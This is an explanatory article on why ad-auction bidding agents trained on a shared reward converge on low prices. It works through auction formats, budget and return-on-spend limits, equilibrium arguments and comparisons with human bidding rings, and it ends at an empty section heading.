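# Collusion among cooperative bidding agents in auctions: why shared rewards lead to low prices and how constraints rule them out

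## Auctions, bidding agents and shared rewards

Collusion among cooperative bidding agents is a pattern of low bidding that can arise when one operator trains many automated bidders together and rewards them all for the same total. The goods still go to the buyers who value them most, or nearly so, but the seller earns little. The problem arises mainly in online advertising, where a website or app auctions off each chance to show an ad to a visitor (an impression) in the moment before the page appears. *Multi-Agent Cooperative Bidding Games for Multi-Objective Optimization in e-Commercial Sponsored Search* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes millions of advertisers and hundreds of billions of auctions a day on e-commerce platforms. Nobody can set that many bids by hand, and advertisers increasingly leave the work to software, often the platform's own.

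### Three ways to set the price

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Suppose an impression is worth $10 to advertiser A and $4 to advertiser B. If A bids $6 and B bids $4, A wins and pays $6, nearly $2 more than it needed to. To bid well, an advertiser has to guess what the others will bid and go just above it.

In a second-price auction, bidders don't need to guess each other's bids. The highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid, so A can bid its full $10 and pay $4. Bidding the true value is the best policy for a bidder with no budget limit, because a lower bid can only lose impressions worth having and a higher bid can only add impressions that cost more than they are worth. A's bid determines whether A wins, but the losing bid alone sets the price and therefore the seller's income.

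Search engines sell several ad positions on one page through the generalized second-price auction (GSP), in which each advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser ranked just below it. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) gives an example with two positions, which bring 200 and 100 clicks an hour, and three advertisers, who value a click at $10, $4 and $2. If everyone bids their value, the first advertiser takes the top position at $4 a click and the second takes the lower one at $2, so the search engine collects $800 and $200 an hour. GSP is the same as the second-price auction when there is only one position, but with several, an advertiser can sometimes earn more by bidding below its value. If the lower position brought 199 clicks instead of 100, the first advertiser would earn ($10 − $4) × 200 = $1,200 an hour by bidding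 truthfully. By bidding $3, it would take the lower position at $2 a click and earn ($10 − $2) × 199 = $1,592.

Many platforms rank ads by the bid multiplied by the predicted click-through rate, which is the chance that a user clicks, and charge the winner the lowest bid that would have kept its place. An ad with a 5% click-through rate and a $2 bid scores 0.10 and beats an ad with a 2% rate and a $3 bid, which scores 0.06. The winner pays 0.06 / 0.05 = $1.20 per click.

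Ad auctions have changed format more than once. Overture, which started selling search ads by keyword auction in 1997, used first-price auctions, and its advertisers kept outbidding each other a cent at a time. Google introduced GSP in February 2002 to stop this, and Overture followed. Then in 2019 Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions, as Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024) note in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by Google researchers. Alibaba's work on cooperative bidding, which supplies most of the early evidence, assumed GSP or the plain second-price rule.

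### Welfare is not revenue

Two quantities measure how well an auction has gone. Social welfare is the total value of the items to those who win them. Revenue is what the winners pay. A payment moves money from the advertiser to the platform and does nothing to change who values the impression most, so the two can come apart completely. Take A and B again, in a second-price auction:

| A's bid (value $10) | B's bid (value $4) | Winner | Social welfare | Revenue | Winner's gain |
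|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4 | A | $10 | $4 | $6 |
| $10 | $1 | A | $10 | $1 | $9 |
| $3 | $4 | B | $4 | $3 | $1 |

Revenue and the winner's gain always add up to welfare. When B lowers its bid from $4 to $1, the platform loses $3, A gains $3, and welfare stays at $10. Welfare falls only when the bidder who values the item less wins, as in the last row, though the platform earns more revenue there than in the second row. Judged by welfare alone, the second row would be a perfect result.

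### Auto-bidding, budgets and return on spend

In auto-bidding, an advertiser states a goal and some limits, and a software agent turns them into a bid for every auction. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, in the oldest version the advertiser sets a daily budget and the agent bids to get as many clicks as possible. Later products let the advertiser set a target cost per sale or ratio of sales to advertising spend.

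Number the day's auctions t = 1, 2, and so on. Let vₜ be the value of impression t to the advertiser, pₜ its price, and xₜ a marker equal to 1 if the agent wins and 0 if it loses. Economists usually assume a bidder that maximises value minus payment, Σ(vₜ − pₜ)xₜ. Auto-bidding agents more often maximise value alone, Σvₜxₜ, because advertisers count clicks or sales and find it hard to put a money value on them. Price then matters only through the limits. There are two common ones:

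- The budget constraint is Σpₜxₜ ≤ B: total spending may not exceed the budget B.
- The return-on-spend constraint is Σvₜxₜ ≥ τ · Σpₜxₜ: the value won must be at least τ times the money spent. A shop with a target of 4 that spends $100 needs at least $400 in sales.

Both limits apply to the whole run of auctions, typically a day's worth, but the agent must bid on each impression as it comes. *Auto-bidding under Return-on-Spend Constraints with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) adds the complication that the agent may not learn what an impression was worth until later, because a sale can follow a click by hours or days.

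Bidding one's value is also not always best for a bidder with a budget. Suppose impressions are worth $10 each to an advertiser with $20 to spend. They cost $4 in the morning, while its rivals still have money, and twenty are for sale at $1 each in the evening. An agent that bids $10 from the start spends the whole budget on five morning impressions, whereas one that bids $2 all day buys all twenty in the evening. The standard correction for a bidder that maximises value minus payment under a budget is to bid v / (1 + α), where α is larger the tighter the budget; here α = 4 gives the $2 bid. Agents that maximise value alone also scale their bids proportionally, either down or up. Platforms estimate the multiplier from past data and keep adjusting it during the day.

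Limits like these make the ordinary measure of welfare less meaningful, since an advertiser with $100 cannot pay for $600 worth of impressions however much it wants them. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore use liquid welfare, which counts for each advertiser the smaller of its budget and its winnings divided by its target τ. An advertiser with a budget of $100, a target of 4 and winnings of $600 counts for $100, because $600 divided by 4 is $150, which is more than its budget. Revenue can never exceed liquid welfare, and the two are equal whenever every agent reaches one of its limits. Agents that maximise value usually do, because unspent money is of no use to them, unless spending more would win them nothing more. If the same advertiser gets its $600 of impressions for $20 and there is nothing left to buy, liquid welfare is still $100 but the platform earns only $20.

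### Bidding as a Markov game

All of this treats prices as external. In a second-price auction, the price is another bidder's bid, and when the other bidders are also learning agents, each agent's best policy depends on everyone else's. The usual model for this is the Markov game, in which several agents act repeatedly in an environment that their actions change.

*A Cooperative-Competitive Multi-Agent Framework for Auto-bidding in Online Advertising* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2021) defines the game as follows. The state is the full condition of the market at a given moment. Each agent's observation is the part of the state it can see, which consists of its remaining budget, the value of the current impression to its advertiser, and the number of auctions still to come. The agent's policy maps this observation to an action, which is a bid. The highest bidder wins, pays the second-highest bid,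 and receives the value of the impression as its reward, while the losers receive zero. The transition to the next state deducts the payment from the winner's budget and brings a new impression. Each agent's policy should maximise its expected total reward over the day, optionally with later rewards discounted by a factor γ.

For example, an agent with $20 and 100 auctions left might bid $2.50 for an impression worth $3. If the next-highest bid is $1.80, the agent wins, pays $1.80 and receives a reward of 3, which leaves it with $18.20 for the remaining 99 auctions. The payment reduces its budget but not its reward, so a low price helps the agent only if the money it saves buys something later.

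Whether the agents compete or cooperate depends on the reward they train on. Wen and colleagues ran the same learning algorithm with individual and shared rewards. With an individual reward, agent i learns from rᵢ, the value it has won itself. With a shared reward, every agent learns from the sum r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ. Suppose an impression is worth $3 to one agent and $5 to another. Under individual rewards, the first agent gets 3 if it wins and 0 if it loses, so it gains by outbidding the second if its budget allows. Under a shared reward, it gets 3 if it wins and 5 if it loses, so it does better by letting the second agent win.

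Sharing a reward also changes what it means to solve the game. When agents have different rewards, there is no single number to maximise, so researchers look for an equilibrium, most often a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. The lecture slides *Multiagent Learning I* explain that when all agents have the same reward, solving the game is like solving a decision problem for a single agent. The goal is to find the combination of policies with the highest shared total. In the auction, that total is the social welfare, which does not include the seller's revenue, so the agents can settle on low prices.

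### How platforms came to shared rewards

In 2006 Edelman and colleagues could largely set aside collusion by bidding robots, because search engines had to authorise bidding software and were unlikely to permit strategies that cut their revenue. Platforms later began to write the software themselves. *PlatformBid* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes companies such as Meta, TikTok and the Chinese video platform Kuaishou as running the sale of ad space, the auction and the bidding themselves. Such a platform wants satisfied advertisers as well as income. An agent that wins at another advertiser's expense does nothing for advertisers as a group, so the platform has a reason to train its customers' agents to cooperate.

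Two teams at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran into this problem in 2018. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sponsored Search Real-time Bidding*, Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2018) trained agents to bid for search ads by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. In a live test on ten ads with separate keywords, the agents raised purchases per unit of advertising cost by about 35% on average over ordinary keyword bids. On a thousand ads at once, the gain was only 6.29%. Zhao and colleagues suspected that competition among the agents caused the drop, although the two trials covered different ads, so comparing them can't confirm this. They then gave each agent a second reward in addition to its own, based on the results of all the agents together, and the gain on the same thousand ads rose to 13.01%.

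The other team worked on display ads at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. *Real-Time Bidding with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes data from nearly 300,000 merchants. That was too many to train an agent for each, and most merchants won too rarely for their own agent to learn much. The team therefore grouped merchants by daily sales and gave each group one agent, which could raise or lower the merchants' own bids by up to 90%. They trained the agents in a simulator built from logged auctions.

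When Jin and colleagues increased the number of clusters from four to thirty, total sales fell, even though more clusters should have allowed finer bidding. The agents bid high in the early auctions, ran out of money and dropped out, which left the late auctions with few bidders and poor matches between shoppers and products. The team observed that the agents would have done better to bid less at the start and save money for the cheaper auctions later. No self-interested agent could count on the others to do that, so the team tried giving all of them one common reward, the total sales of all merchants. Total sales were then somewhat higher in simulation.

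The cure was thus a form of joint restraint from the beginning. Jin and colleagues had no reason to worry about where the restraint might stop, because they assumed that every merchant would spend its whole budget. On that assumption the platform's income is simply the sum of the budgets, whatever any single impression costs. They also argued that higher sales would bring the platform more advertising money in the long run. (Their paper calls the merchants' sales "revenue", which is easy to misread as the platform's income.)

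By 2021 two groups working with Alibaba had identified the defect. Guan and colleagues wrote that both of the 2018 systems failed to exclude solutions in which all the advertisers in an auction "bid an extremely low price on purpose". Three of the five people behind the 2018 search-ad system co-wrote this criticism. Such solutions do not reduce the advertisers' total sales, and they easily satisfy the advertisers' spending limits. Outside bidders, the advertisers who still set bids by hand, offered some protection because the shared policy did not control them, but their number was falling as more advertisers signed up for automatic bidding. Wen and colleagues also warned, in an argument that did not depend on outside bidders, that agents that cooperate may learn to bid low together, which reduces the platform's revenue.

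Economists already used "collusion" in a related sense. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes algorithmic collusion as the case where independent pricing algorithms learn to keep prices above the competitive level. Among cooperative bidding agents, collusion means that training has produced a set of policies that together keep prices low. The term does not imply that the software intends this or that the advertisers, who only enter their goals and limits, have agreed to it with one another.

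## How a shared reward comes to favour low prices

The seller's income in a second-price auction depends on the highest losing bid. Agents that bid for their own advertisers keep that bid up because each wants to win. Under a shared reward, an agent that values an impression less than another agent does has no reason to come close to winning it. Whether it also has a reason to bid low depends on whether the reward ignores payments, subtracts them, or ignores them while each agent must keep to a budget. We first assume that the platform's agents are the only bidders and that the seller accepts any price.

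### Rewards that count only value

Suppose an impression is worth $10 to agent A and $8 to agent B. If both bid their values, A wins and pays $8. If A bids 10 cents and B bids 8 cents, A wins and pays 8 cents. The shared reward is $10 in both cases because it counts only the winner's value.

This works for any number of agents and auctions. The reward is Σvₜ, where vₜ is the value of impression t to the agent that wins it. If every bid is multiplied by the same positive number c, the bids stay in the same order, so the same agents win and the reward does not change. Each price is one of the bids, so prices and revenue are also multiplied by c. With c = 0.01, any set of policies that reaches the highest possible total value becomes one that reaches it at a hundredth of the revenue. The same is true when ads are ranked by bid times click-through rate, since c multiplies every ad's score, and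 in first-price auctions, where the price is the highest bid instead of the second-highest.

The free factor appears in the bidding formulas of Alibaba's researchers. To maximise total sales, Guan and colleagues derived a bid of αⱼ × (predicted chance of a purchase after a click) × (price of the product), where αⱼ is a number common to all ads in auction j. Multiplying these bids by the click-through rates ranks the ads by expected sales, whatever αⱼ is. Only the problem's constraints determine αⱼ. In the 2018 search-ad system of Zhao and colleagues, each agent chose only one of a hundred multipliers for the coming hour, and the auction engine applied it to the predicted purchase rate of every impression. If all the agents had cut their multipliers in the same proportion, the same ads would have won.

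High prices don't change this sort of reward either. With c = 100, A pays $800 for a $10 impression and the reward is still 10. Counting value alone therefore permits low prices without favouring them. Two sets of bids in the same order earn the same reward, so the price level a learning algorithm reaches depends on where the bids started and how the agents happened to explore. A consistent downward push on prices requires the agents' learning to depend in some way on what they pay.

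### Rewards that subtract payments

The simplest way to make the shared reward account for spending is to subtract the price of each impression. The reward becomes Σ(vₜ − pₜ), where pₜ is the price of impression t. This is the advertisers' joint profit. In the example with values of $10 and $8, joint profit is $2 when the price is $8 and nearly $10 when the price is near zero.

As long as the winner stays the same, each dollar off the price adds a dollar to the reward. If V is the total value won and P the revenue at some starting set of bids, multiplying all bids by c gives a reward of V − cP, which rises in a straight line as c falls. The price therefore falls to the floor price, the lowest the seller will accept, or to zero if the seller has not set one. Everything the advertisers gain comes out of the seller's revenue.

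The price can be low even when the winner bids its full value, because the second-highest bid sets the price. A can bid its full $10 while B bids nothing. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Coordinated Dynamic Bidding in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Budgets*, credit Graham and Marshall (1987) with the rule that, in a single second-price auction without budgets, a group of bidders does best if one representative bids its true value and the rest bid zero. Chen and colleagues studied an agency that bids over many auctions for several advertisers, each with its own budget and an interest in value minus payments. They proved that any joint plan within the budgets can be replaced by one in which the group makes at most one non-zero bid per auction and every member does at least as well in expectation. Roughly, this is because a losing bid from inside the group can only raise what another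 member pays.

The rule that every agent except the one with the highest value bids zero requires somebody to know all the values, as an agency does. Agents that see only their own values can't follow that rule exactly, but they can all scale their bids down. For example, each agent can bid one hundredth of its value without knowing the others' values, and the bids stay in the same order as the values. Wen and colleagues' agents could have done this, even though they could not see each other's values.

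### Rewards that count value under a budget

Agents that maximise value within a spending limit benefit from low prices only when they can use the savings to buy something more. Two auctions are enough to show how this works.

Agents A and B each have a budget of $8. The first impression is worth $10 to A and $8 to B, and the second is worth $10 to A and $4 to B. Neither agent may bid more than it has left. If both bid their values, A wins the first impression, pays $8 and has nothing left, so B gets the second for nothing. The total value is $14, although $20 was available. If both halve their bids, A wins both impressions, paying $4 for the first and $2 for the second. The table shows the results for several levels of bidding.

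| Bids as a share of value | First impression | Second impression | Total value | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | A pays $8.00 | B pays $0 | $14 | $8.00 |
| 80% | A pays $6.40 | B pays $1.60 | $14 | $8.00 |
| 65% | A pays $5.20 | A pays $2.60 | $20 | $7.80 |
| 50% | A pays $4.00 | A pays $2.00 | $20 | $6.00 |
| 1% | A pays $0.08 | A pays $0.04 | $20 | $0.12 |

When bids equal values, the two impressions would cost A $12 together. A can afford both with its $8 once bids fall to just under two thirds of value. Lowering bids that far raises total value from $14 to $20, while the platform's revenue stays at about $8. The platform gave the agents a shared reward to encourage this restraint. Lowering bids further can't raise total value and only reduces the platform's revenue. But the shared reward is 20 in each of the last three rows, so it gives the agents no reason to prefer the third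 row to the fifth.

In general, let Pᵢ be what agent i would pay if all agents bid their values and it could afford every impression that it values more than the other agents do. Scaling all bids by c changes this payment to cPᵢ. Once c is below the smallest of the ratios Bᵢ/Pᵢ, where Bᵢ is agent i's budget, no budget binds and every impression goes to the agent that values it most. Lowering c further doesn't change the reward, just as it didn't without budgets. When c is above that ratio, tight budgets push the agents towards lower prices, though not always smoothly, as the second row of the table shows.

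A budget therefore discourages only bids that are too high, since these exhaust the money and lower the shared reward, while bidding too low has no such effect. Agents that explore at random will keep moving away from high bids, and nothing pushes them back up from low ones. Wen and colleagues gave the same explanation for the low bids they observed, saying that their agents, whose reward did not include payments, had learned to bid low to keep more of their budgets. Saving explains why prices fall to the point where budgets stop binding, but any further fall has to come from caution or from drift across the range where changing the bids does not change the reward.

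Caution about running out of budget can explain much of the low bidding. Suppose that the same pair of impressions arrives twice on busy days, and that the agents use one multiplier for the whole day because they can't tell in the morning which kind of day it is. At bids equal to values, A would need $24 to win all four impressions. Its $8 is enough only if bids are no more than a third of value. Agents trained on both kinds of day will therefore do best with a multiplier of about a third, and on a quiet day the platform will collect $4, half of what it could have collected for the same total value. If agents could lower their bids once they noticed that the day was busy, they would not need to bid so low on quiet days.

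Other spending limits also favour low bids, which is the core of Guan and colleagues' argument about collusion. Their advertisers had a daily budget and often a cap on average cost per click. Halving all bids halves the payments and leaves clicks and sales unchanged, so bids that met the limits still meet them, and bids that broke them come closer to doing so. The return-on-spend constraint works the same way. If A must win $2 of value for each dollar it spends, it can pay at most $5 for the $10 impression. Bids equal to values break the constraint, and bids at five eighths of value or less satisfy it. None of these limits sets a minimum on what an advertiser pays.

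Guan and colleagues used "global profit" to mean the advertisers' total merchandise sales, before ad costs, when they wrote that collusion leaves it intact. Once those costs are deducted, collusion raises the advertisers' profit. They added that collusion would remove the platform's motive to work for the common good, and they responded by setting a minimum on revenue.

### Why the agents stay at low prices

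Low prices matter more under a shared reward because no single agent can do better by abandoning them. Let R(π₁, …, πₙ) be the expected shared reward when each agent i follows policy πᵢ, and suppose that a particular combination of policies gives the highest R that the agents can reach within their budgets. If agent i could raise its own reward by switching alone to another policy within its budget, the switch would also raise R, because agent i's reward is R. This would contradict the assumption that the original combination gives the highest R. So no agent can gain by switching alone, and the combination is a Nash equilibrium.

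Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, call this observation obvious and credit it to Marschak and Radner's 1972 work on the economics of teams. It also holds for long sequences of auctions if one treats an agent's complete plan for the day, including its response to every situation, as a single choice. It holds for groups too, because if two or more agents could gain by switching together, R would not have been at its maximum.

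The two-auction example shows why an agent trained on a shared reward keeps its bids low. When everyone bids 1% of value, B could bid $1 for the first impression, win it and pay 10 cents. An agent with an individual reward would make that bid, since B's own winnings would rise from nothing to $8. But the shared reward would fall from 20 to 18, so an agent trained on it learns not to. B therefore wins no impressions, whereas it won one when everyone bid their values. The shared reward is still higher than it was then, because A's gain is larger than B's loss.

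The proof requires only that each agent follow a policy that does well in combination with the others' policies, and training selects for such policies. The agents don't need to remember earlier auctions, threaten each other, exchange messages or know that the others are bidding low.

Knowing that an outcome is an equilibrium does little to explain how agents reach it, though. When the reward counts only value and A bids its full $10, B can bid 8 cents or $8 without affecting the reward, so both low and high prices can be equilibria. If the reward also subtracts payments, it falls by as much as B raises the price A pays, so training will discourage B from raising it. With budgets, raising the price does harm only if A would have used the money.

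Learning algorithms also rarely find the best combination of policies in a large game. They make small improvements until no small change helps, and may stop at a local optimum. Emmons and colleagues illustrate this with two identical driverless taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The taxis earn 2 if they split up and 1 if both drive the same way. If both have to follow the same rule, the best they can do is each toss a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can improve on that alone, although together they could earn 2 by agreeing who goes where.

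Their main theorem generalises the example. If the players are interchangeable and all use the same strategy, any local optimum among such shared strategies is a Nash equilibrium, even against large changes by a single player. The theorem is relevant to bidding because platforms often train one network for many advertisers. Guan and colleagues used one network for all ads with the same goal, and Wen and colleagues let their agents share the network's parameters. The theorem fits these cases only approximately, since Wen's network also received each agent's identity as an input, and advertisers with different budgets are interchangeable only if the budgets are treated as drawn at random after the policy is set. Where the theorem does apply, either a low-price policy or a higher-price one can be stable without being the best available.

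The proof also depends on all agents having exactly the same reward. The agents of Zhao and colleagues also had individual rewards, and Rawat describes them as learning from the sum of their individual and shared rewards. For the impression worth $10 to A and $8 to B, B then receives 8 + 8 = 16 if it wins and 0 + 10 = 10 if it loses, so it will try to outbid A. If the impression is worth only $4 to B, it receives 4 + 4 = 8 for winning and 10 for losing, so it does better by letting A win. Leaving budgets aside, a rival therefore competes if its value is more than half the highest, but not if its value is lower than that. Guan and colleagues' criticism of the system is therefore partly right. The system did not exclude low prices, but it made them harder to sustain where two advertisers valued an impression about equally.

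### When suppression pays

Bid suppression occurs when several agents bid less than they would if each competed for itself. In the discussion so far, it has had no downside for the agents. In practice, they can lose impressions by doing it, and in some markets they save very little.

**Keeping the bids in order.** Suppressing bids loses no value only if the agent with the highest value still makes the highest bid. This is easy when agents can bid any amount, but software often restricts bids to fixed steps. In the simulations that Wen and colleagues ran on logged auctions, each agent chose among 21 levels between 0 and 5, a step of 0.25. If two agents with values of 10 and 8 bid half their values, they bid 5 and 4. A twentieth of their values would be 0.50 and 0.40, but both round to 0.50. If the tie is broken at random, the average value won falls from 10 to 9. On a coarse scale, very low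 bids therefore reduce the average value won when agents don't know each other's values.

The protection in that simulation was weaker than one might expect from 21 levels. Each agent represented a group of advertisers and chose an average bid, which the system then adjusted for each advertiser according to how much the impression was worth to it. The advertisers in a group could therefore keep their order at any level above zero. The lowest of these levels, 0.25, is a twentieth of the highest, so an agent could cut bids by up to 95% and still preserve that order. In the display-ad system of Jin and colleagues, an agent could not lower a merchant's bid below a tenth of what the merchant had entered, which limited the cut to 90%.

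Outside bidders, such as advertisers who set bids by hand, keep bidding regardless of what the agents do. Let d be the higher of the floor price and the highest outside bid. If the agents bid their values, the price is the higher of d and the second-highest value among them. If every agent except the one with the highest value drops out, the price is d. The agents save the difference, which is zero if d already set the price. For example, two agents with values of $10 and $8 save $5 if the highest outside bid is $3, but nothing if it is $9.

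Chen and colleagues constructed a case in which one member never saves anything. Its value for an impression is between 0 and 2. The other member's value is either between 0 and 1 or between 4 and 5, and the highest outside bid is always between 1 and 5. The first member can win only when the second member's value is below 1, and the outside bid is then higher than the second member's value. The second member therefore never affects the price the first one pays, so it cannot lower that price by holding back.

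Outside bidders also make it risky to scale all bids down. If A and B bid a tenth of their values, $1 and 80 cents, the outside bidder wins the impression with its bid of $3, so A has to bid above $3 to keep it. B can drop out while A bids in full, which lowers the price without losing the impression, but an agent that sees only its own value can't be sure whether it has the higher one. The more outside bidders there are, the more often a mistaken low bid loses an impression, and the stronger the reason to bid high.

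An agency that knows all the values doesn't have this problem. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders*, a separate group from the Alibaba team, worked out when such coordination pays for agents that maximise value under a return-on-spend constraint. In their model N agents compete with outside bids in repeated second-price auctions, and the agents' values all come from the same distribution. Under coordination only the agent with the highest value bids. Whether this helps depends on the quantity

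Δ = E[(v₂ − d)⁺ − (d − v₁)⁺],

where v₁ and v₂ are the highest and second-highest values in the group, d is the outside bid or floor, E is the average over many auctions, and (x)⁺ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The first term is the saving from the previous paragraphs. The second is a possible loss. Agents of this kind bid above their values, because they can make up for an overpriced impression with a cheap one, so they sometimes win at a price d that is higher than v₁.

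If Δ is zero or more, coordination raises each agent's expected value minus payments by at least Δ/N per auction under any bidding algorithm that never bids below value. If Δ is negative, coordination makes every agent worse off under at least one such algorithm. When values and outside bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Δ is 0 for a group of two, 0.1 for three and 1/6 for four. The gain is therefore more certain in large groups, where the second-highest value is likely to beat the outside bid. For a standard family of bidding algorithms, coordination also never lowers the group's total value in the long run, even when Δ is negative.

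In simulations by Guan, Zhang and colleagues, outside bids set the price once the agents stopped competing with each other. The researchers reported value and value minus payments, from which the payments here are calculated. For two agents with values between 0 and 1 and outside bids between 0 and 0.9, the group's payments fell from 0.654 to 0.446 per auction, almost exactly the average outside bid of 0.45. The value it won rose slightly, from 0.643 to 0.666. With four agents, values drawn from real auction prices, and outside bids raised by a random factor of up to two, the group's payments rose from 0.660 to 0.773 because it won far more impressions, worth 0.928 per auction instead of 0.620. Against strong outsiders, agents can use the money they save by not competing with each other to win more, and the group may end up spending more than before.

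If every advertiser always spends its whole budget, suppressing prices can't reduce the platform's revenue. It only lets advertisers buy more impressions with the same money. Both of the 2018 systems come close to this case. Zhao and colleagues defined the task as maximising purchases at a fixed daily cost for each ad, and compared methods at equal cost. Jin and colleagues set merchants' budgets at between a third and all of what they would have spent in the same auctions with their own bids and no budget limit. The merchants spent over 99% of this money in every case. A policy that cut the platform's revenue would have left budgets unspent, so the shared reward did no such damage in this test.

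The condition fails when the agents can win everything they want and still have money left. In the two-auction example, the budgets total $16, but revenue never exceeds $8, because A can buy only two impressions and B's money has little use once A can afford both. This is more likely when budgets are large and impressions are scarce. Suppression also makes it more likely because it lowers the price of each impression.

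The effect of budget size on the incentive to keep prices low depends on the reward. When agents are rewarded only for the value they win, the incentive is strongest under tight budgets and disappears under ample ones, where a range of prices gives the same reward. Ample budgets strengthen the incentive if the reward also subtracts payments. Chen and colleagues found this in simulations of groups of 5 and 15 advertisers, using bidding data from iPinYou, a Chinese advertising company. As budgets grew, advertisers who bid independently competed away nearly all their joint profit, so the gain from coordinating increased.

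## How this differs from bidding rings and from separately trained agents

Economists studied joint low bidding long before software placed bids. Members of a bidding ring agree to limit competition among themselves, but each still wants the item. The theory of rings is largely about how members handle this conflict. Agents trained on one shared reward don't have this conflict, so they don't need most of the arrangements that a ring does, and many of the usual remedies against collusion don't work on them because those remedies rely on the conflict.

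### How a ring picks its bidder and shares the gain

*Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions* (Graham and Marshall, 1987) draws on interviews with ring members and with auctioneers who fought rings. A typical ring appointed one member to bid for everyone. After the sale, the members held a private auction, called a knockout, to decide who would keep the item. They then shared the difference between the knockout price and the price paid at the sale. One retired auctioneer said that in 40 years he had never attended an auction without a ring.

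In their model of a second-price auction, the knockout comes before the sale. The ring center, a banker from outside the auction, pays each member a fixed sum P. Each member gives the center a sealed report of its value for the item. The center tells the member with the highest report to bid that amount at the sale and the others to stay out. If the chosen member wins, it pays the seller the auction price and pays the center any amount by which the second-highest report in the ring exceeds that price.

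Suppose the members A, B and C value the item at $10, $8 and $5, and the highest outside bid is $3. Without a ring, A wins and pays $8. With the ring, A pays $3 to the seller and $5 to the center. A's total is still $8, but $5 of it now goes to the ring. The center chooses P so that it breaks even on average:

P = E[G] / K,

where K is the number of members and G is the second-highest value in the ring minus the highest outside bid, or zero if that is negative. If every auction were like this one, P would be a third of $5, about $1.67. A would gain $3.67 instead of $2, and B and C would gain $1.67 each instead of nothing.

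Members have no reason to lie in their reports, because P is fixed in advance and a member who wins pays in total the highest competing bid or report. The same reasoning makes bidding one's true value the best strategy in an ordinary second-price auction. Graham and Marshall acknowledged, however, that two members could secretly agree to report only the higher of their two values, which would cheat the rest of the ring.

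A ring depends heavily on these side payments. McAfee and McMillan (1992), in *Bidding rings*, compared a "strong" cartel, whose members can pay each other and keep newcomers out, with a "weak" one, whose members cannot pay each other. The strong cartel in effect auctions the item again among its members. The weak cartel can do no better than have everyone submit the same bid, which leaves the choice of winner to chance. If A and B both bid $3.10, the average value won is $9 instead of $10, and either of them could win for certain by bidding a cent more. Hendricks, McAfee and Williams (2014), in *Auctions and Bid Rigging*, add that identical bids are easy to detect. Identical bidding became much less common after the US Federal Trade Commission prosecuted many cases in the mid-twentieth century.

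Rings that meet repeatedly have more options. Hendricks and colleagues describe members who take turns as the only bidder, or who keep a tally of past wins and balance them over time. If someone cheats, the others can return to competitive bidding, and everyone pays high prices until they restore the agreement. More elaborate schemes waste less of the gain but require more communication, which makes discovery more likely.

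Like a strong cartel, a team of agents with a shared reward can give the item to the right member, but the team needs no side payments to do so. An agent that stays out receives the winner's value as its own reward, so it needs no compensation, though its advertiser may well need some. In the two-auction example, B won nothing once prices were low, and a human B would have demanded part of A's savings or left the ring.

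### Why cheating tempts more in first-price auctions

In a second-price auction, the ring's chosen member bids what it would have bid without a ring. *Bidder collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2006) explains why this deters other members from breaking the agreement. If the chosen member, A, bids $10, another member, B, can win only by bidding more and paying $10 for an item worth $8 to it. In a first-price auction, the ring saves money only if A lowers its bid to just above the outside bid of $3. B can then bid slightly more than A and win the item for little more than $3.

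Marshall and Marx distinguish a ring that can only recommend bids from one that controls them. A ring that only recommends bids can still suppress the bids of every member but one in a second-price auction, but they proved that it can't in a first-price auction. There, the top bid has to be high enough to discourage the other members from outbidding it. Another member must then sometimes bid just below it, because otherwise the top bidder would lower its bid and the others would again be tempted to outbid it.

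Their example shows how little such a ring may save. Bidder 1 values the item at 1, bidder 2 usually at 0.75 but occasionally at 0.5, and an outsider at 0.25. Without a ring, bidder 1 bids 0.75 because it doesn't know which value bidder 2 has. If they share this information in a ring, bidder 1 can bid 0.5 when bidder 2's value is 0.5, as long as bidder 2 bids just below that. The ring saves nothing when bidder 2's value is 0.75, and it never gets the price down to the outsider's value of 0.25.

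A ring that submits its members' bids for them can suppress all internal competition in both first-price and second-price auctions, as long as the members expect to gain from joining. Members may still cheat by bidding under another name, which makes collusion less profitable in first-price auctions but has no effect in second-price auctions.

A platform that runs all the bidding software also controls the bids, but a shared reward removes the motive to cheat as well. The table shows what B receives if it stays out and if it outbids A, with the same values and outside bid as before. In the second-price auction, A bids $10 and B has to bid just over that. In the first-price auction, A bids $3.10 and B bids $3.20.

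| What B's reward counts | Second-price: stays out | Second-price: outbids A | First-price: stays out | First-price: outbids A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's own profit | $0 | −$2 | $0 | $4.80 |
| The value B wins | $0 | $8 | $0 | $8 |
| The value everyone wins | $10 | $8 | $10 | $8 |
| Everyone's profit | $7 | −$2 | $6.90 | $4.80 |

The top row shows the human ring, where a member gains by cheating only in the first-price auction. The second row shows an auto-bidding agent that works for its own advertiser and has money to spare. It has a reason to cheat in both formats, because price matters to it only through its spending limits. So the second-price rule keeps a ring together only if its members care about each payment. Under either shared reward, B loses by outbidding A in both formats.

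First-price auctions retain one protection against collusion. As Hendricks and colleagues note, a ring that lowers its top bid will sometimes lose to an outsider who would otherwise have lost, so the ring doesn't keep all of the gain from colluding. Agents with a shared reward run the same risk when they bid low against outside bidders.

According to Graham and Marshall, bidding rings try to hide from the auctioneer, who raises the reserve price when he suspects one. With cooperative bidding agents, the platform that sells the ad space also trains the bidders. It can read every bid and change the reward, but it still has to notice that prices are lower than they should be.

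### Auto-bidders with a coordinator

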